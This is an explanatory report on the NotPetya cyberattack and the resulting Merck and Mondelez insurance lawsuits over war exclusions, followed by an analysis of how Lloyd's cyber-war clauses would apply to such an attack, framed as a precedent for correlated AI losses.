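# The NotPetya insurance lawsuits and war exclusions as a precedent for correlated AI losses

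## The NotPetya attack and the insurance policies it tested

NotPetya is malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world on June 27, 2017. Writers on AI insurance cite it because one compromised software update led to claims on many policies at once, and because several insurers refused to pay by invoking an exclusion written for war. A fault in an AI model that thousands of companies use could also lead to many claims at once.

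### The attack

The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies doing business in Ukraine used to send invoice and tax data to the government. Merck, a US pharmaceutical company, ran it on a server in its Ukrainian office. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, described the attack in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), drawing on Merck's own investigation and the parties' experts. Some time before April 14, 2017, the attackers got hold of the program's source code and the system that sent updates to customers. They built backdoors (hidden means of access) into the updates, and Merck's server, which checked for new versions automatically, took in the altered software. The attackers could then send commands into customers' networks and extract information, disguising this traffic as routine checks for updates. On June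 27 they released NotPetya through the same program.

The malware spread inside a network without anyone having to open a file. It used a flaw in Microsoft software that had become public through a leak of US National Security Agency tools (Council on Foreign Relations, 2018). It also stole users' login credentials, according to a court complaint the food company Mondelez later filed. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all. Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, The Register (2019) reported.

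NotPetya encrypted data on each machine and left the computer unable to start, then displayed a demand for payment in exchange for a key. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours. The ransom note disguised the malware's function, which Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's RMS, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, describes as pure sabotage. If the attack had been ordinary criminal extortion, insurers would have had little reason to invoke a war exclusion.

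The malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where the oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz were among the companies infected. The Council on Foreign Relations put the number of infected computers at about 200,000. The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). That figure is hard to reconcile with the losses multinationals reported, and it may be the share of infected machines rather than of financial losses. The New Jersey court found no evidence that the malware had injured or killed anyone.

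### What it cost, and what insurers owed

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion. *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* (Bateman 2020) attributes it to the insurance industry's leading loss estimation service, Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (July 2019) cites only PCS's internal research for the number, so the figure is an informed estimate rather than an audited total.

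Figures for individual companies are also hard to reconcile. Verisk puts the damage to FedEx at about $1 billion, up from the $300 million the company first disclosed, and Bateman puts Merck's claimed losses at $1.3 billion or more. Yet the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), counted nearly $1 billion in losses for a FedEx subsidiary, a Pennsylvania hospital system and a large US drug manufacturer combined.

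In PCS's table of past events, three malware outbreaks were more expensive than NotPetya: Mydoom in 2004 ($38 billion), Sobig in 2003 ($37 billion) and ILOVEYOU in 2000 ($15 billion). NotPetya stood out because insurers bore so much of the damage. It cost them more than $3 billion, whereas WannaCry, another 2017 outbreak, did an estimated $4 billion of damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million. Verisk attributes the difference to NotPetya hitting larger companies, whose property policies also covered income lost while operations were down.

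Two claims made up more than 80% of that insured loss. One was Merck's, which accounted for about $2 billion according to *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018). Without the two, Verisk writes, the effect on the industry would have resembled that of a nasty hailstorm in a single US state. NotPetya was therefore less of a mass event for insurers than its reputation suggests, because although hundreds of companies suffered losses together, most of the insured loss came from a couple of very large policyholders.

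### The policies

Most of the insured loss fell on all-risk property policies. These policies cover damage to property from any cause they do not expressly exclude, even one that nobody foresaw. The policyholder must first show that the loss falls within the policy's basic terms. An insurer that relies on an exclusion (a clause that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover) must then prove that the exclusion applies.

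Large companies buy this cover from many insurers. Merck had 26 all-risk policies stacked in three layers, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. The first layer pays once losses pass the deductible, and each higher layer starts where the one below runs out. Each insurer covers a percentage of one or more layers. This spreads the loss from a factory fire among many insurers, but one insurer can also hold shares of many companies' losses. Zurich American, for example, insured Mondelez and also had a share of Merck's program.

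Property policies pay for physical loss or damage, but encrypting a computer's data can leave the machine physically intact. Merck's policy defined physical damage to include "destruction, distortion or corruption of any computer data", and another clause covered income lost when a malicious act against the company disabled its computers. Mondelez's policy also covered electronic data and programs, and mentioned damage from malicious code.

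Insurers nonetheless describe most NotPetya claims as "silent cyber". Cover is silent when it exists only because a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk, and affirmative when the policy names the risk and says it is insured. Verisk attributes about 85% of the insured loss to property policies without affirmative cyber cover, and Evans, writing eight months earlier, put the silent share at roughly 90%. The label is imprecise, because Merck's and Mondelez's policies did mention damaged data, and Bateman says in a note that he calls Merck's cover silent for simplicity. He is still right that insurers may not have written these policies with cyberattacks in mind, and that they can end up owing money for a risk they never collected premiums for. Merck also held affirmative cyber policies, but it turned to its property insurers because the cyber policies had relatively low limits.

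### Why losses that arrive together are different

Insurers can manage an unpriced risk if it affects one policyholder at a time. They worry far more about correlated losses, where one cause affects many policyholders at once. They call exposure to such losses accumulation or aggregation.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $1 million and a 1% chance per year of a full loss. Expected claims are 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year, so a premium of $10,000 per policy would cover them on average. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million, and claims would reach $20 million or more in a year about once every 300 years.

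Now suppose that a single cause triggers all the losses or none. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99.5 million. On average, 99 years in 100 have no claims, and the other has $1 billion in claims, equal to a century of premiums at $10,000 per policy. An insurer that looked only at its average claims, or at a quiet decade, could not tell the two portfolios apart.

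| | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | about $3.1 million | about $99.5 million |
| Cost of a one-in-a-hundred year | under $20 million | $1 billion |

Real portfolios fall somewhere in between, and even a small correlation can do harm. If every pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the policies were independent, where n is the number of policies. With 1,000 policies and a correlation of 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, and the standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to about $10.4 million. Selling more policies usually makes results steadier, but it helps little once the shared cause accounts for most of the variance.

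Insurers can pass on part of their risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. This works best when a bad year in one region coincides with ordinary years elsewhere. Malware can hit many regions and industries at once, and Bateman notes that insurers then find it hard to limit, diversify or swap their exposure as they might for natural disasters. He cites an industry model in which a future malware outbreak does up to $193 billion of damage, about twenty times the estimate for NotPetya.

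### Why policies exclude war

War was the first source of correlated losses that insurers faced. In the seventeenth century, the standard London marine policy covered enemy capture along with storms and other perils of the sea. *Miller's Marine War Risks*, a legal handbook, describes an early exclusion from 1739, when tension with France led underwriters to remove "capture and seizure" from a policy. Other underwriters were willing to insure the excluded risk separately, and seem to have found it very profitable. Storms could also sink ships in convoy, but enemies deliberately sought them out. In 1780 an enemy captured all but eight ships of a British convoy of 63, and the losses ruined several of these underwriters.

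*Revisiting the five powers war risk exclusion* (Kilpatrick, 2024) traces what followed. In 1898 the Lloyd's market in London resolved to put a standard war exclusion in all marine policies, leaving war risk to a separate market. That market could not cover the risk from mines and submarines in the First World War, and the British and US governments took on much of it. They did so again in the Second World War. In 1949 the chairman of the US Maritime Commission told Congress that the cover needed in wartime was "beyond the financial capacity of the insurance companies."

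The exclusion came later on land. Muir-Wood describes how Cuthbert Heath, an underwriter at Lloyd's, sold cover against Zeppelin raids on London in 1915. Heath estimated the expected damage from the number of airships, their bomb loads and the built-up share of the city, then multiplied the result by six to set the price. Insurers could therefore cover war while the damage stayed small enough to calculate. After the bombing of cities in Ethiopia and Spain in 1936, British insurers agreed that standard fire cover would exclude war from the start of 1937.

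US courts have given a similar rationale. In an earlier case over Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces used in Vietnam, the New Jersey appeals court explained that a war exclusion relieves insurers of risks they cannot evaluate. Bateman also cites accumulation (the risk of many policyholders claiming at once) and a moral worry that payouts might soften the consequences of a state's own aggression. Whether the exclusion applies, though, depends on who caused the loss and how, not on how large it was. An equally large outbreak started by criminals for money would have remained covered unless another exclusion applied.

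Insurers also widened the war exclusion over time. Josephine Wolff, in Brookings' *How the NotPetya attack is reshaping cyber insurance*, connects the phrase "in time of peace or war" to Pearl Harbor. Insurers had refused life insurance claims for people killed in the attack, and their families argued that the United States did not declare war until the next day. The added phrase let insurers apply the exclusion without a declared war, though they still had to show a hostile or warlike act by a government or its agents.

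### Attribution and refusal

Insurers therefore needed an attribution for NotPetya, meaning a finding about who carried out the attack and whether a state was behind it. On February 15, 2018, the UK Foreign Office held the Russian military responsible in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. It cited the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets. Hours later the White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilize Ukraine. Five other governments joined them, by Bateman's count. The Russian embassy in London said there was no evidence for the British accusation, as TASS reported in *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations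 an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of cyberattacks and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya.

The insurance industry disagreed about whether a Russian military operation of this kind counted as war. Guy Carpenter (2018), a reinsurance broker, reported a study by its sister company Marsh, whose experts argued that NotPetya was not war because the harm was purely economic, the victims were civilians far from any battlefield, and the malware did not support a military use of force. Marsh is an insurance broker and has an interest in clients' confidence that cyber policies will pay.

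In July 2017, Merck had notified its property insurers of its loss. They replied with a reservation of rights, a letter that keeps an insurer's defenses open while it investigates. In March 2018, the month after the governments' statements, most of the insurers still in the case at the 2023 appeal sent a second letter that expressly raised the war exclusion. The timing suggests that public attribution made the defense look usable, though the insurers' own consultant, Kroll, also concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated the attack. Merck sued on August 2, and most of these insurers denied the claim on August 20. Some other insurers on Merck's program paid.

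Zurich took the same position on Mondelez's claim of about $100 million. Wolff cites a refusal letter of June 1, 2018, while Muir-Wood dates the rejection to early October. Mondelez sued in Illinois on October 10.

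## The Merck and Mondelez lawsuits, 2018 to 2024

### Mondelez v. Zurich

Zurich denied Mondelez's claim for more than $100 million twice. *Insurance in Times of War* (Masters, 2022) recounts the events as described in Mondelez's complaint. Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, then denied the claim on June 1, 2018. It withdrew the denial on July 18 and reinstated it on October 9, with additional defenses but no new facts. Masters, an insurance lawyer, thinks the withdrawal may have been related to Zurich's public statements in March 2018, which described NotPetya as ransomware. Those statements would have made it harder for Zurich to persuade a jury that the attack was an act of war.

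Zurich's policy expressly covered damage to data and software from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". But it excluded loss that resulted "directly or indirectly" from hostile or warlike action by a government, a military force or their agents, whatever else contributed to the loss. Read together, the two clauses covered malicious code unless a state had used it in a hostile or warlike way. Garrie and Rosen (2019), in *'Act Of War' Questions In Cyberattack Insurance Case*, described the suit as the first to test a war exclusion against a cyberattack.

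The case went to a jury in Cook County, Illinois, in October 2022. The jurors had to decide whether the exclusion applied and how many policy limits were available. Mondelez said the malware had disabled two sets of servers on separate days. The policy defined an occurrence as a "discrete event", so if the jury had found two occurrences, Mondelez could have claimed up to two limits.

The companies settled before the jury answered either question. They announced the settlement on October 27, the day the two-week trial was due to close, according to *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022). They did not disclose the terms, and the case ended without a ruling on the exclusion. Zurich said only that "the parties have mutually resolved the matter," according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

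Some observers saw the settlement as a concession. Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon told The Record that Zurich had been "in a bit of hot water", and Liberatore (2022), in *Mondelez Deal With Zurich Adds Weight To NJ Court Decision*, linked the settlement to Merck's earlier win in the trial court. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and unpredictability of a jury verdict. Zurich did not give up the legal argument. It and other insurers were still appealing the Merck ruling, and its lawyers argued that appeal little more than three months after the settlement.

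### Merck at trial

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its 26 all-risk policies. It sued more than twenty insurers and reinsurers in New Jersey, most of which settled or otherwise left the case. By the time of the appeal, the court counted eight still in dispute, with $699,475,000 at stake, just under 40% of Merck's total cover. The eight included Zurich American and National Union, an AIG company. ACE American, for which the case is named, was not one of them, although Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) lists it among them.

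All of the disputed policies had materially the same exclusion. It removed cover for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" if the action came from any of the following:

- a government or sovereign power, or an authority that maintains or uses armed forces
- military, naval or air forces
- an agent of any of these

In December 2021, Judge Thomas Walsh granted Merck partial summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when no factual dispute could change the answer. Walsh observed that no court had applied a war exclusion to "anything remotely close to the facts herein." Both sides knew that cyberattacks had become more common and that some came from states, he reasoned, yet the insurers had used virtually the same wording for many years. He therefore concluded that Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to "traditional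 forms of warfare."

### The appeal

The insurers got permission to appeal, and three judges heard the case in February 2023. Liberatore (2023), in *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*, reports that AIG's lawyer called Merck's losses "collateral damage" from a Russian attack meant to cripple Ukraine. Merck's lawyer replied that more than 80% of the losses had occurred in the United States. Judge Heidi Currier, who later wrote the opinion, seemed to find this telling and asked how the action could have been warlike. The location of the damage is a weak test by itself, though, because a missile strike can be warlike even if the missile strays over a border.

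The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court affirmed the ruling on May 1, 2023. The court began with the insurers' burden of proving that the exclusion applied, which New Jersey courts treat as substantial.

The judges next set out the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly. An exclusion must be specific, plain, clear and prominent, and if its words can have two meanings, the court adopts the one that favors coverage. The judges acknowledged that a court may not invent an ambiguity or write the policyholder a better policy than the one it bought. They cited several cases in which New Jersey courts had enforced exclusions against policyholders. In one, a cemetery's claim over stolen body parts was barred because the facts plainly fit an exclusion for failing to "properly dispose of a deceased body".

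The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe NotPetya, and relied on dictionary meanings of "hostile" such as "adverse", "antagonistic" and "unfriendly". They argued that the exclusion covered any government act that showed ill will or a wish to harm. The court rejected this reading, holding that the exclusion "requires the involvement of military action" and that the insurers could win only if the court stretched "hostile" to its outer limit.

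The insurers' definition was very broad. Taken literally, it could remove cover whenever a government's agents vandalized a warehouse or set fire to a shop out of spite. But the court could have chosen a reading between ill will and military action, such as destructive acts by one state against another. That reading would have suited the insurers much better, and the court did little to explain why the exclusion's words rule it out.

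### The earlier war-exclusion cases

For further support the court looked to earlier disputes over similar clauses. None involved a cyberattack, and none interpreted exactly the same words.

| Case | Cause of the loss | Did the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vanderbilt* (1920) | A German submarine sank the passenger ship Lusitania | Yes: a state's navy acted during a war |
| *Stanbery* (1953) | A mine killed a US soldier in Korea | Yes: Korea was a war in the ordinary sense, though Congress had not declared one |
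| *International Dairy* (1970) | A military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon | Yes: the flare was part of military operations |
| *Pan Am* (1974) | Hijackers destroyed an airliner | No: the insurers could not tie the loss to war between governments |
| *Holiday Inns* (1983) | Factional fighting damaged a Beirut hotel | No: the factions were not states or close to it |
| *Diamond Shamrock* (1992) | Agent Orange injured US soldiers in Vietnam | Yes: the herbicide's only foreseeable use was to wage war |
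| *Universal Cable* (2019) | Hamas fired rockets from Gaza into Israel | No: Hamas was not acting as a sovereign power |

The court concluded that judges had never applied such exclusions "outside the context of a clear war or concerted military action". That is accurate, and the precedents are consistent with the court's reading, but they do not settle it. Insurers had won when a state's armed forces were fighting a war, and had lost mainly because the damage was not done by a government or anything close to one. None of the listed cases involved a government that deliberately caused destruction without using armed force, which is what the insurers said had happened here.

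The insurers relied on *Diamond Shamrock*, the closest local precedent. They pointed out that the court in that case had applied the exclusion even though it did not mention herbicides. The judges answered that the earlier decision concerned soldiers injured in a war by a chemical made for that war, and that it did not support excluding a non-military injury to civilians from a non-military agent.

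*International Dairy* was probably better for the insurers. The milk plant was a civilian business that nobody had aimed at, and the court said that a hostile act need not involve a weapon. Putting out a navigation light could qualify if someone did it for a hostile purpose. The Lusitania's passengers were civilians too, so the New Jersey judges' emphasis on NotPetya having struck "non-combatant" companies could not decide the case. Merck's case differed from the milk plant's because the flare was linked to the fighting around Saigon.

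The judges also drew an analogy with *Queen Insurance* (1922), in which two merchant ships collided while sailing in convoy because of the war. Faulty navigation caused the collision, so the owner's war-risk policy did not cover the loss. The court thought NotPetya was similarly remote from any military action. The comparison is not very convincing, because the collision was an accident, whereas whoever released NotPetya meant it to destroy data. The same malware also wrecked computers both at Merck and in Ukraine.

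### What the court left open

The trial judge did not need to decide whether Russia launched NotPetya, which Merck disputed, and the appeals court did not decide it either. The appeals court held that the exclusion did not cover this kind of attack, whether a private actor or a government was behind it. No New Jersey court tested the governments' public statements blaming Russia.

The court also declined the insurers' request to define which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. Elsewhere in the opinion, it read such clauses as requiring a clear link to war or, failing that, to "a military action or objective." Under that wording, the exclusion could well apply to malware that shut down an air defense network before a bombing raid, and it might also apply to the malware's incidental damage to civilian computers. The case therefore does not establish that a cyberattack can never be an act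 of war for insurance purposes.

### The case against the ruling

*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by the law firm Kennedys, is one of the fullest criticisms of the trial ruling. It points out that the exclusion does not contain the word "traditional". It adds that the trial judge quoted a dictionary definition of "hostile" as "characteristic of an enemy" but never explained why NotPetya did not meet it. It also objects to the argument based on the exclusion's unchanged wording, because if a state's cyberattack was already a hostile act, insurers had no more need to mention it than to list bombs, airplanes or rockets.

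This is a good objection to the trial judge's reasoning, since a new weapon should not escape a general exclusion merely because it is new. On appeal, a lawyer for the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, the insurers' trade association, made the related argument that insurers cannot be expected to list every act within a "categorical exclusion", and that refusing to enforce this one would cast doubt on others whenever something new happened. The objection applies less to the appeals court's reasoning, because that court required military action but did not require the policy to use the word "cyber".

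The trade association went on to claim that any unfriendly act by a state, of any nature, fell within the exclusion. That was the insurers' broadest position and their weakest. A narrower argument, which relied on the facts of the Russia–Ukraine conflict, came after the appeal. Menapace and Kennedy (2023), in *Brief for Amici Curiae Experts in International Law*, made it to the New Jersey Supreme Court on behalf of five specialists in cyber and military law who had worked in US defense, justice and homeland security. (An amicus brief is an argument from someone who is not a party to the case.)

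In their brief, the specialists mainly disputed the appeals court's description of NotPetya as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Russia and Ukraine had been in armed conflict since 2014, and the White House had tied NotPetya to that conflict in its 2018 statement. The specialists also said the judges had confused the attack's route with its target. The attackers had little to gain from damaging M.E.Doc's maker, but its software gave them a way into Ukraine's government and economy. The specialists argued that if a bomb had disabled the same computers, nobody would doubt that the act could be hostile or warlike, even if the computers' owners were bystanders.

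The insurers asked the Supreme Court for a trial on the facts, not a declaration that NotPetya was an act of war, and they seem to have had a point. On summary judgment, a court must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the losing side, which was the insurers. The appeals court called NotPetya "a non-military cyberattack against an accounting software provider", despite considerable evidence that Russian military intelligence had released it to harm Ukraine. The court could have accepted that evidence as true and still held that the exclusion requires armed force. It did not quite do so, and its reference to a "military action or objective" makes the disputed facts look relevant.

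### The case for the ruling

Four scholars of international law, including Chimène Keitner, supported Merck. They argued that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant armed force between rival states, and that the US government had been careful not to widen those terms as cyberattacks became common. Keitner also warns in *International Law and Insurance Litigation*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, that what courts say about war in an insurance case may "spill over" into other areas, with unintended consequences.

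The former officials disagreed with these scholars about international law, but probably neither view should control a property policy. *Stanbery* had held that "war" in a private contract takes its ordinary meaning rather than a technical one. The laws of armed conflict may well govern a cyberattack that a company's insurance buyer would never think of as warlike. Keitner accepts that insurance law provides the main framework for these disputes.

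The arguments from insurance practice seem stronger. A group of insurance law professors told the appeals court that the drafting history of war exclusions supported Merck, and that the insurers had left readily available cyber clauses out of their policies. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed on behalf of manufacturers and other business groups, Pastor and Strutt gave the Supreme Court the example of CL380, a standard clause available since 2003 that excludes damage from using a computer or malicious code "as a means of inflicting harm". According to the brief, some of Merck's other insurers had put cyber exclusions in their policies before NotPetya, but none of the insurers in the appeal had used CL380.

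This partly answers Kennedys' objection. New Jersey courts may ask whether clearer wording would have put a matter beyond question, and such wording existed. But CL380 applies to criminals as well as states, so it would have removed much of the malware cover that Merck's policies expressly gave. An insurer that wanted to exclude state attacks but still cover crime would have needed a more selective clause, and the London market did not publish model clauses of that kind for cyber policies until November 2021.

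Pastor and Strutt call those later clauses a "tacit admission" that the old exclusion did not apply to cyberattacks. That goes too far, because an insurer being sued over a clause has reason to clarify it whatever it originally meant. They also quote an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, who in 2018 called the exclusion's scope a "gray area". That remark is somewhat at odds with their claim that the wording is clear, though under New Jersey's rules Merck would win whether the wording is clear or ambiguous.

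The insurance industry also argued that a company as large as Merck should not benefit from rules designed to protect policyholders. The counterargument was that insurers had written the exclusion as standard text, without Merck's help. If courts varied its meaning with the buyer's sophistication, the same words could cover a restaurant but not a drug company. The appeals court had based its decision on the plain meaning of the wording, so it did not need to give Merck the benefit of the doubt as a weaker party.

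### The settlement and the ruling's force

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed on July 19, 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal (Carrier Management, 2023), but the case settled before the court ruled. On January 3, 2024, just before the scheduled oral argument, three insurers notified the court that it would not go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The settlement terms are confidential, so nobody outside the case knows how much of the disputed $699 million Merck recovered.

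The appeals court's opinion remained in place. Because the court published it, New Jersey trial courts must follow it in cases with the same policy wording and comparable facts. The state's Supreme Court can rule differently in a later case.

Courts in other states don't have to follow the opinion, but they are likely to, because war exclusions use similar wording across the industry. Masters also notes that the principles Merck relied on, including the narrow reading of exclusions, are generally accepted in the United States. After the trial ruling, Johnson, in *Russian Warfare*, a comment in the *Minnesota Law Review*, thought Illinois might be next to adopt the same approach, but the Mondelez settlement removed the obvious opportunity for a court there to do so. A judge who wanted to rule differently could point to the court's refusal to define the exclusion's scope, or to a fuller record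 of Russia's military aims.

Keitner thinks the same dispute may not recur, because many insurers have since changed their policies to specify which cyberattacks they cover.

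## How insurers rewrote their exclusions, first for cyberattacks and then for AI

### Ending silent cyber in property policies

The changes began with property policies, which had borne most of the insured NotPetya damage. In January 2019 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK insurers, told them to plan how to reduce cyber exposure they had taken on unintentionally. That July, Lloyd's (2019), a London marketplace where many underwriters sell insurance, required all policies either to affirm cyber cover or to exclude it. The rule applied to policies on the buyer's own property, including all-risk policies, from January 1, 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability insurance and reinsurance during 2020 and 2021.

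Lloyd's let its underwriters choose whether to affirm or exclude cyber cover. Their trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), offered two model clauses for property policies, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401, in *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (2019). The LMA's list of *Cyber Clauses* (2026) classes LMA 5401 as an exclusion and LMA 5400 as an exclusion with a "limited writeback", which restores some of the cover the clause removes.

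For a company in Merck's position, this change probably matters more than any new definition of war. If a property policy excludes damage from malicious code, the insurer doesn't need to show who released the code or why. With such an exclusion, Merck would have had to rely on its smaller cyber policies.

Silent cover still exists, though. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), attributes inconsistent wordings to the rush to meet the deadlines, and notes that insurers outside Lloyd's can still choose to leave a policy silent on cyber risk.

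### New clauses for state attacks

Insurers could not exclude malware from standalone cyber policies, because companies buy those policies to cover it. Most of these policies had a war exclusion, often in the old language of "warlike action". According to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), many also had an exception to that exclusion for "cyberterrorism", which some policies defined broadly enough to include attacks with political objectives. An insurer could therefore prove that an attack was warlike and still have to pay the claim.

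On November 25, 2021, the LMA published four replacements in *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses*. All four exclude war and at least some "cyber operations", a term that covers a state's use of computers to disrupt or destroy information in another state's systems. An insurer using these clauses would not have to show the military action that the New Jersey court required in Merck's case. The clauses differ in which state attacks they exclude, as Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* summarized:

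| Clause | State cyberattacks excluded |
|---|---|
| LMA 5564 (No. 1) | All of them |
| LMA 5565 (No. 2) | Attacks in the course of war, certain retaliatory attacks between major powers, and attacks with a "major detrimental impact" on a state; lower limits apply to other state attacks |
| LMA 5566 (No. 3) | The same attacks as No. 2, but without lower limits for the rest |
| LMA 5567 (No. 4) | The same attacks as No. 3, except that some computers outside the affected state keep their cover |

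The association's clauses were optional, but Lloyd's soon made some exclusion of this kind compulsory. A bulletin of August 16, 2022 required one in every standalone cyber policy from March 31, 2023, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) describes the rule as removing losses from "any state backed cyber-attack", but the minimum requirements, which Simmons & Simmons set out, were narrower. Underwriters had to:

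- exclude losses from war, if the policy did not already do so
- exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities
- make clear whether the policy covers computers outside the affected state
- set out a robust way of attributing an attack to a state

In January 2023, before the rule took effect, the LMA revised its clauses. The "A" versions have a looser attribution rule than the originals, and the "B" versions have none.

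### Applying LMA 5567A to NotPetya

The LMA intended these clauses for cyber policies, so they would not have appeared in the property policies Merck sued over. NotPetya is still a good test of them because it spread far beyond the country it targeted. The revised fourth clause, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (LMA 5567A), is the most useful to apply because it is the version that preserves cover for some computers outside the targeted country.

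The insurer would first have to show that a state directed or controlled the attack. Under the original 2021 clause, the main factor was whether the government of the country where the damaged computer was located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and the clause specified that "no loss shall be paid". The United States blamed Russia about seven and a half months after NotPetya, so under this clause Merck could have waited that long for any payment on its American computers. The revised clause drops the freeze on payment and lets both sides use any "objectively reasonable evidence", including official attribution.

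Attributing NotPetya to Russia would probably have been the insurer's easiest task, since seven governments had blamed Russia and the insurers' own consultant agreed. Other attacks may be much harder to attribute. Guy Carpenter (2022) points out that governments may keep their findings private, let diplomacy influence them, or contradict one another. Even when the hackers are known, it may be unclear how much help from a state makes the attack the state's own.

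The next issue is whether Russia carried out NotPetya "as part of a war". LMA 5567A defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, declared or not. The insurer could point to the conflict in Ukraine, while Merck could cite Marsh's experts, who argued that NotPetya did not support a military use of force. The clause does not define "part of a war", so a court could reasonably rule for either side.

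If the insurer won that argument, Merck would lose its cover everywhere. The exception for computers in other countries applies only to the separate exclusion for attacks that turn a state into an "impacted state", not to attacks carried out as part of a war.

If NotPetya was not part of a war, the insurer would have to show that Ukraine was an impacted state, meaning that it suffered a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defense, or on its functioning because of disruption to an essential service. The clause lists financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples. According to the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*, the malware interrupted the normal operation of banking, power, airports and metro services in Ukraine. The insurer would have a reasonable but not certain case, because this is good evidence of disruption to essential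 services but does not show how long the interruptions lasted or how badly they affected the country as a whole.

Even then, the insurer would owe for Merck's computers outside Ukraine, unless the countries where they were located were also impacted states. NotPetya caused losses at a Pennsylvania hospital system, but nothing suggests that it seriously impaired the functioning of the United States, where Merck said it had suffered most of its losses. The revised clause also excludes only "that part" of a loss that meets its tests, so the insurer could refuse to pay for the Ukrainian office and still owe for the rest.

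| Finding about NotPetya | Merck's computers in Ukraine | Merck's computers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a war | Excluded | Excluded |
| Not part of a war, but Ukraine was an impacted state | Excluded | Covered |
| Not part of a war, and Ukraine was not an impacted state | Covered | Covered |

Most of Merck's payout would therefore depend on whether NotPetya was part of a war, which is close to what Merck and its insurers were already arguing about. People in the industry have sometimes described the new clauses as covering more. In The Record's *Lloyd's of London says its controversial cyberwar exclusions could hit profits*, Aon's Craig Dunn said that if a Russian cyberattack hit a multinational's systems in wartime Ukraine, the policy would still cover resulting losses in the United States or Britain. That may be true of some policies, but it is hard to reconcile with LMA 5567A if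 the attack was part of the war.

Insurance Day's *Cyber market's tussle over scope of war exclusions heats up* reports that the broker WTW addressed this gap by negotiating cover for clients whose computers were outside the warring countries, as long as the country where the computers were had not suffered a major detrimental impact. The reinsurer Munich Re warned that such cover could create unmanageable exposures if it became common, and argued that even property policies usually exclude collateral war damage, although geography makes that damage easier to contain.

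Lloyd's largely sided with Munich Re. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), it barred its underwriters from using clauses that keep this wartime cover in ordinary cyber policies, effective January 1, 2025. They may still sell the cover through a "clear and distinct coverage grant", such as a separate product. If a war led to another attack like NotPetya, a multinational with a standard Lloyd's policy could now be worse off than Merck was, unless it had bought the extra cover.

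### Are the new clauses clearer?

John Neal, the chief executive of Lloyd's, defended its rule by saying that insurers could not be left "debating the cover at the point of loss". Patrick Tiernan, its chief of markets, told journalists that Lloyd's saw the change as "separation" rather than exclusion, Dyson (2023) reported for S&P Global. Underwriters could still insure severe state attacks, but they had to price the risk separately and hold more capital against it. Lloyd's would assume that such an attack could cost them the full limit of every exposed policy unless they could prove otherwise, for example by capping payouts for that risk.

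Tom Draper of the cyber insurer Coalition also argued to Dyson that the clauses may give buyers cover they never had before, or would have had to go to court to confirm. This is fair for many peacetime attacks. Under LMA 5567A, an insurer cannot refuse a claim merely because the hackers worked for a government. LMA 5564 excludes all state attacks, and a company with an old exclusion for "hostile" acts could not be sure it was covered if no court in its state had interpreted the exclusion.

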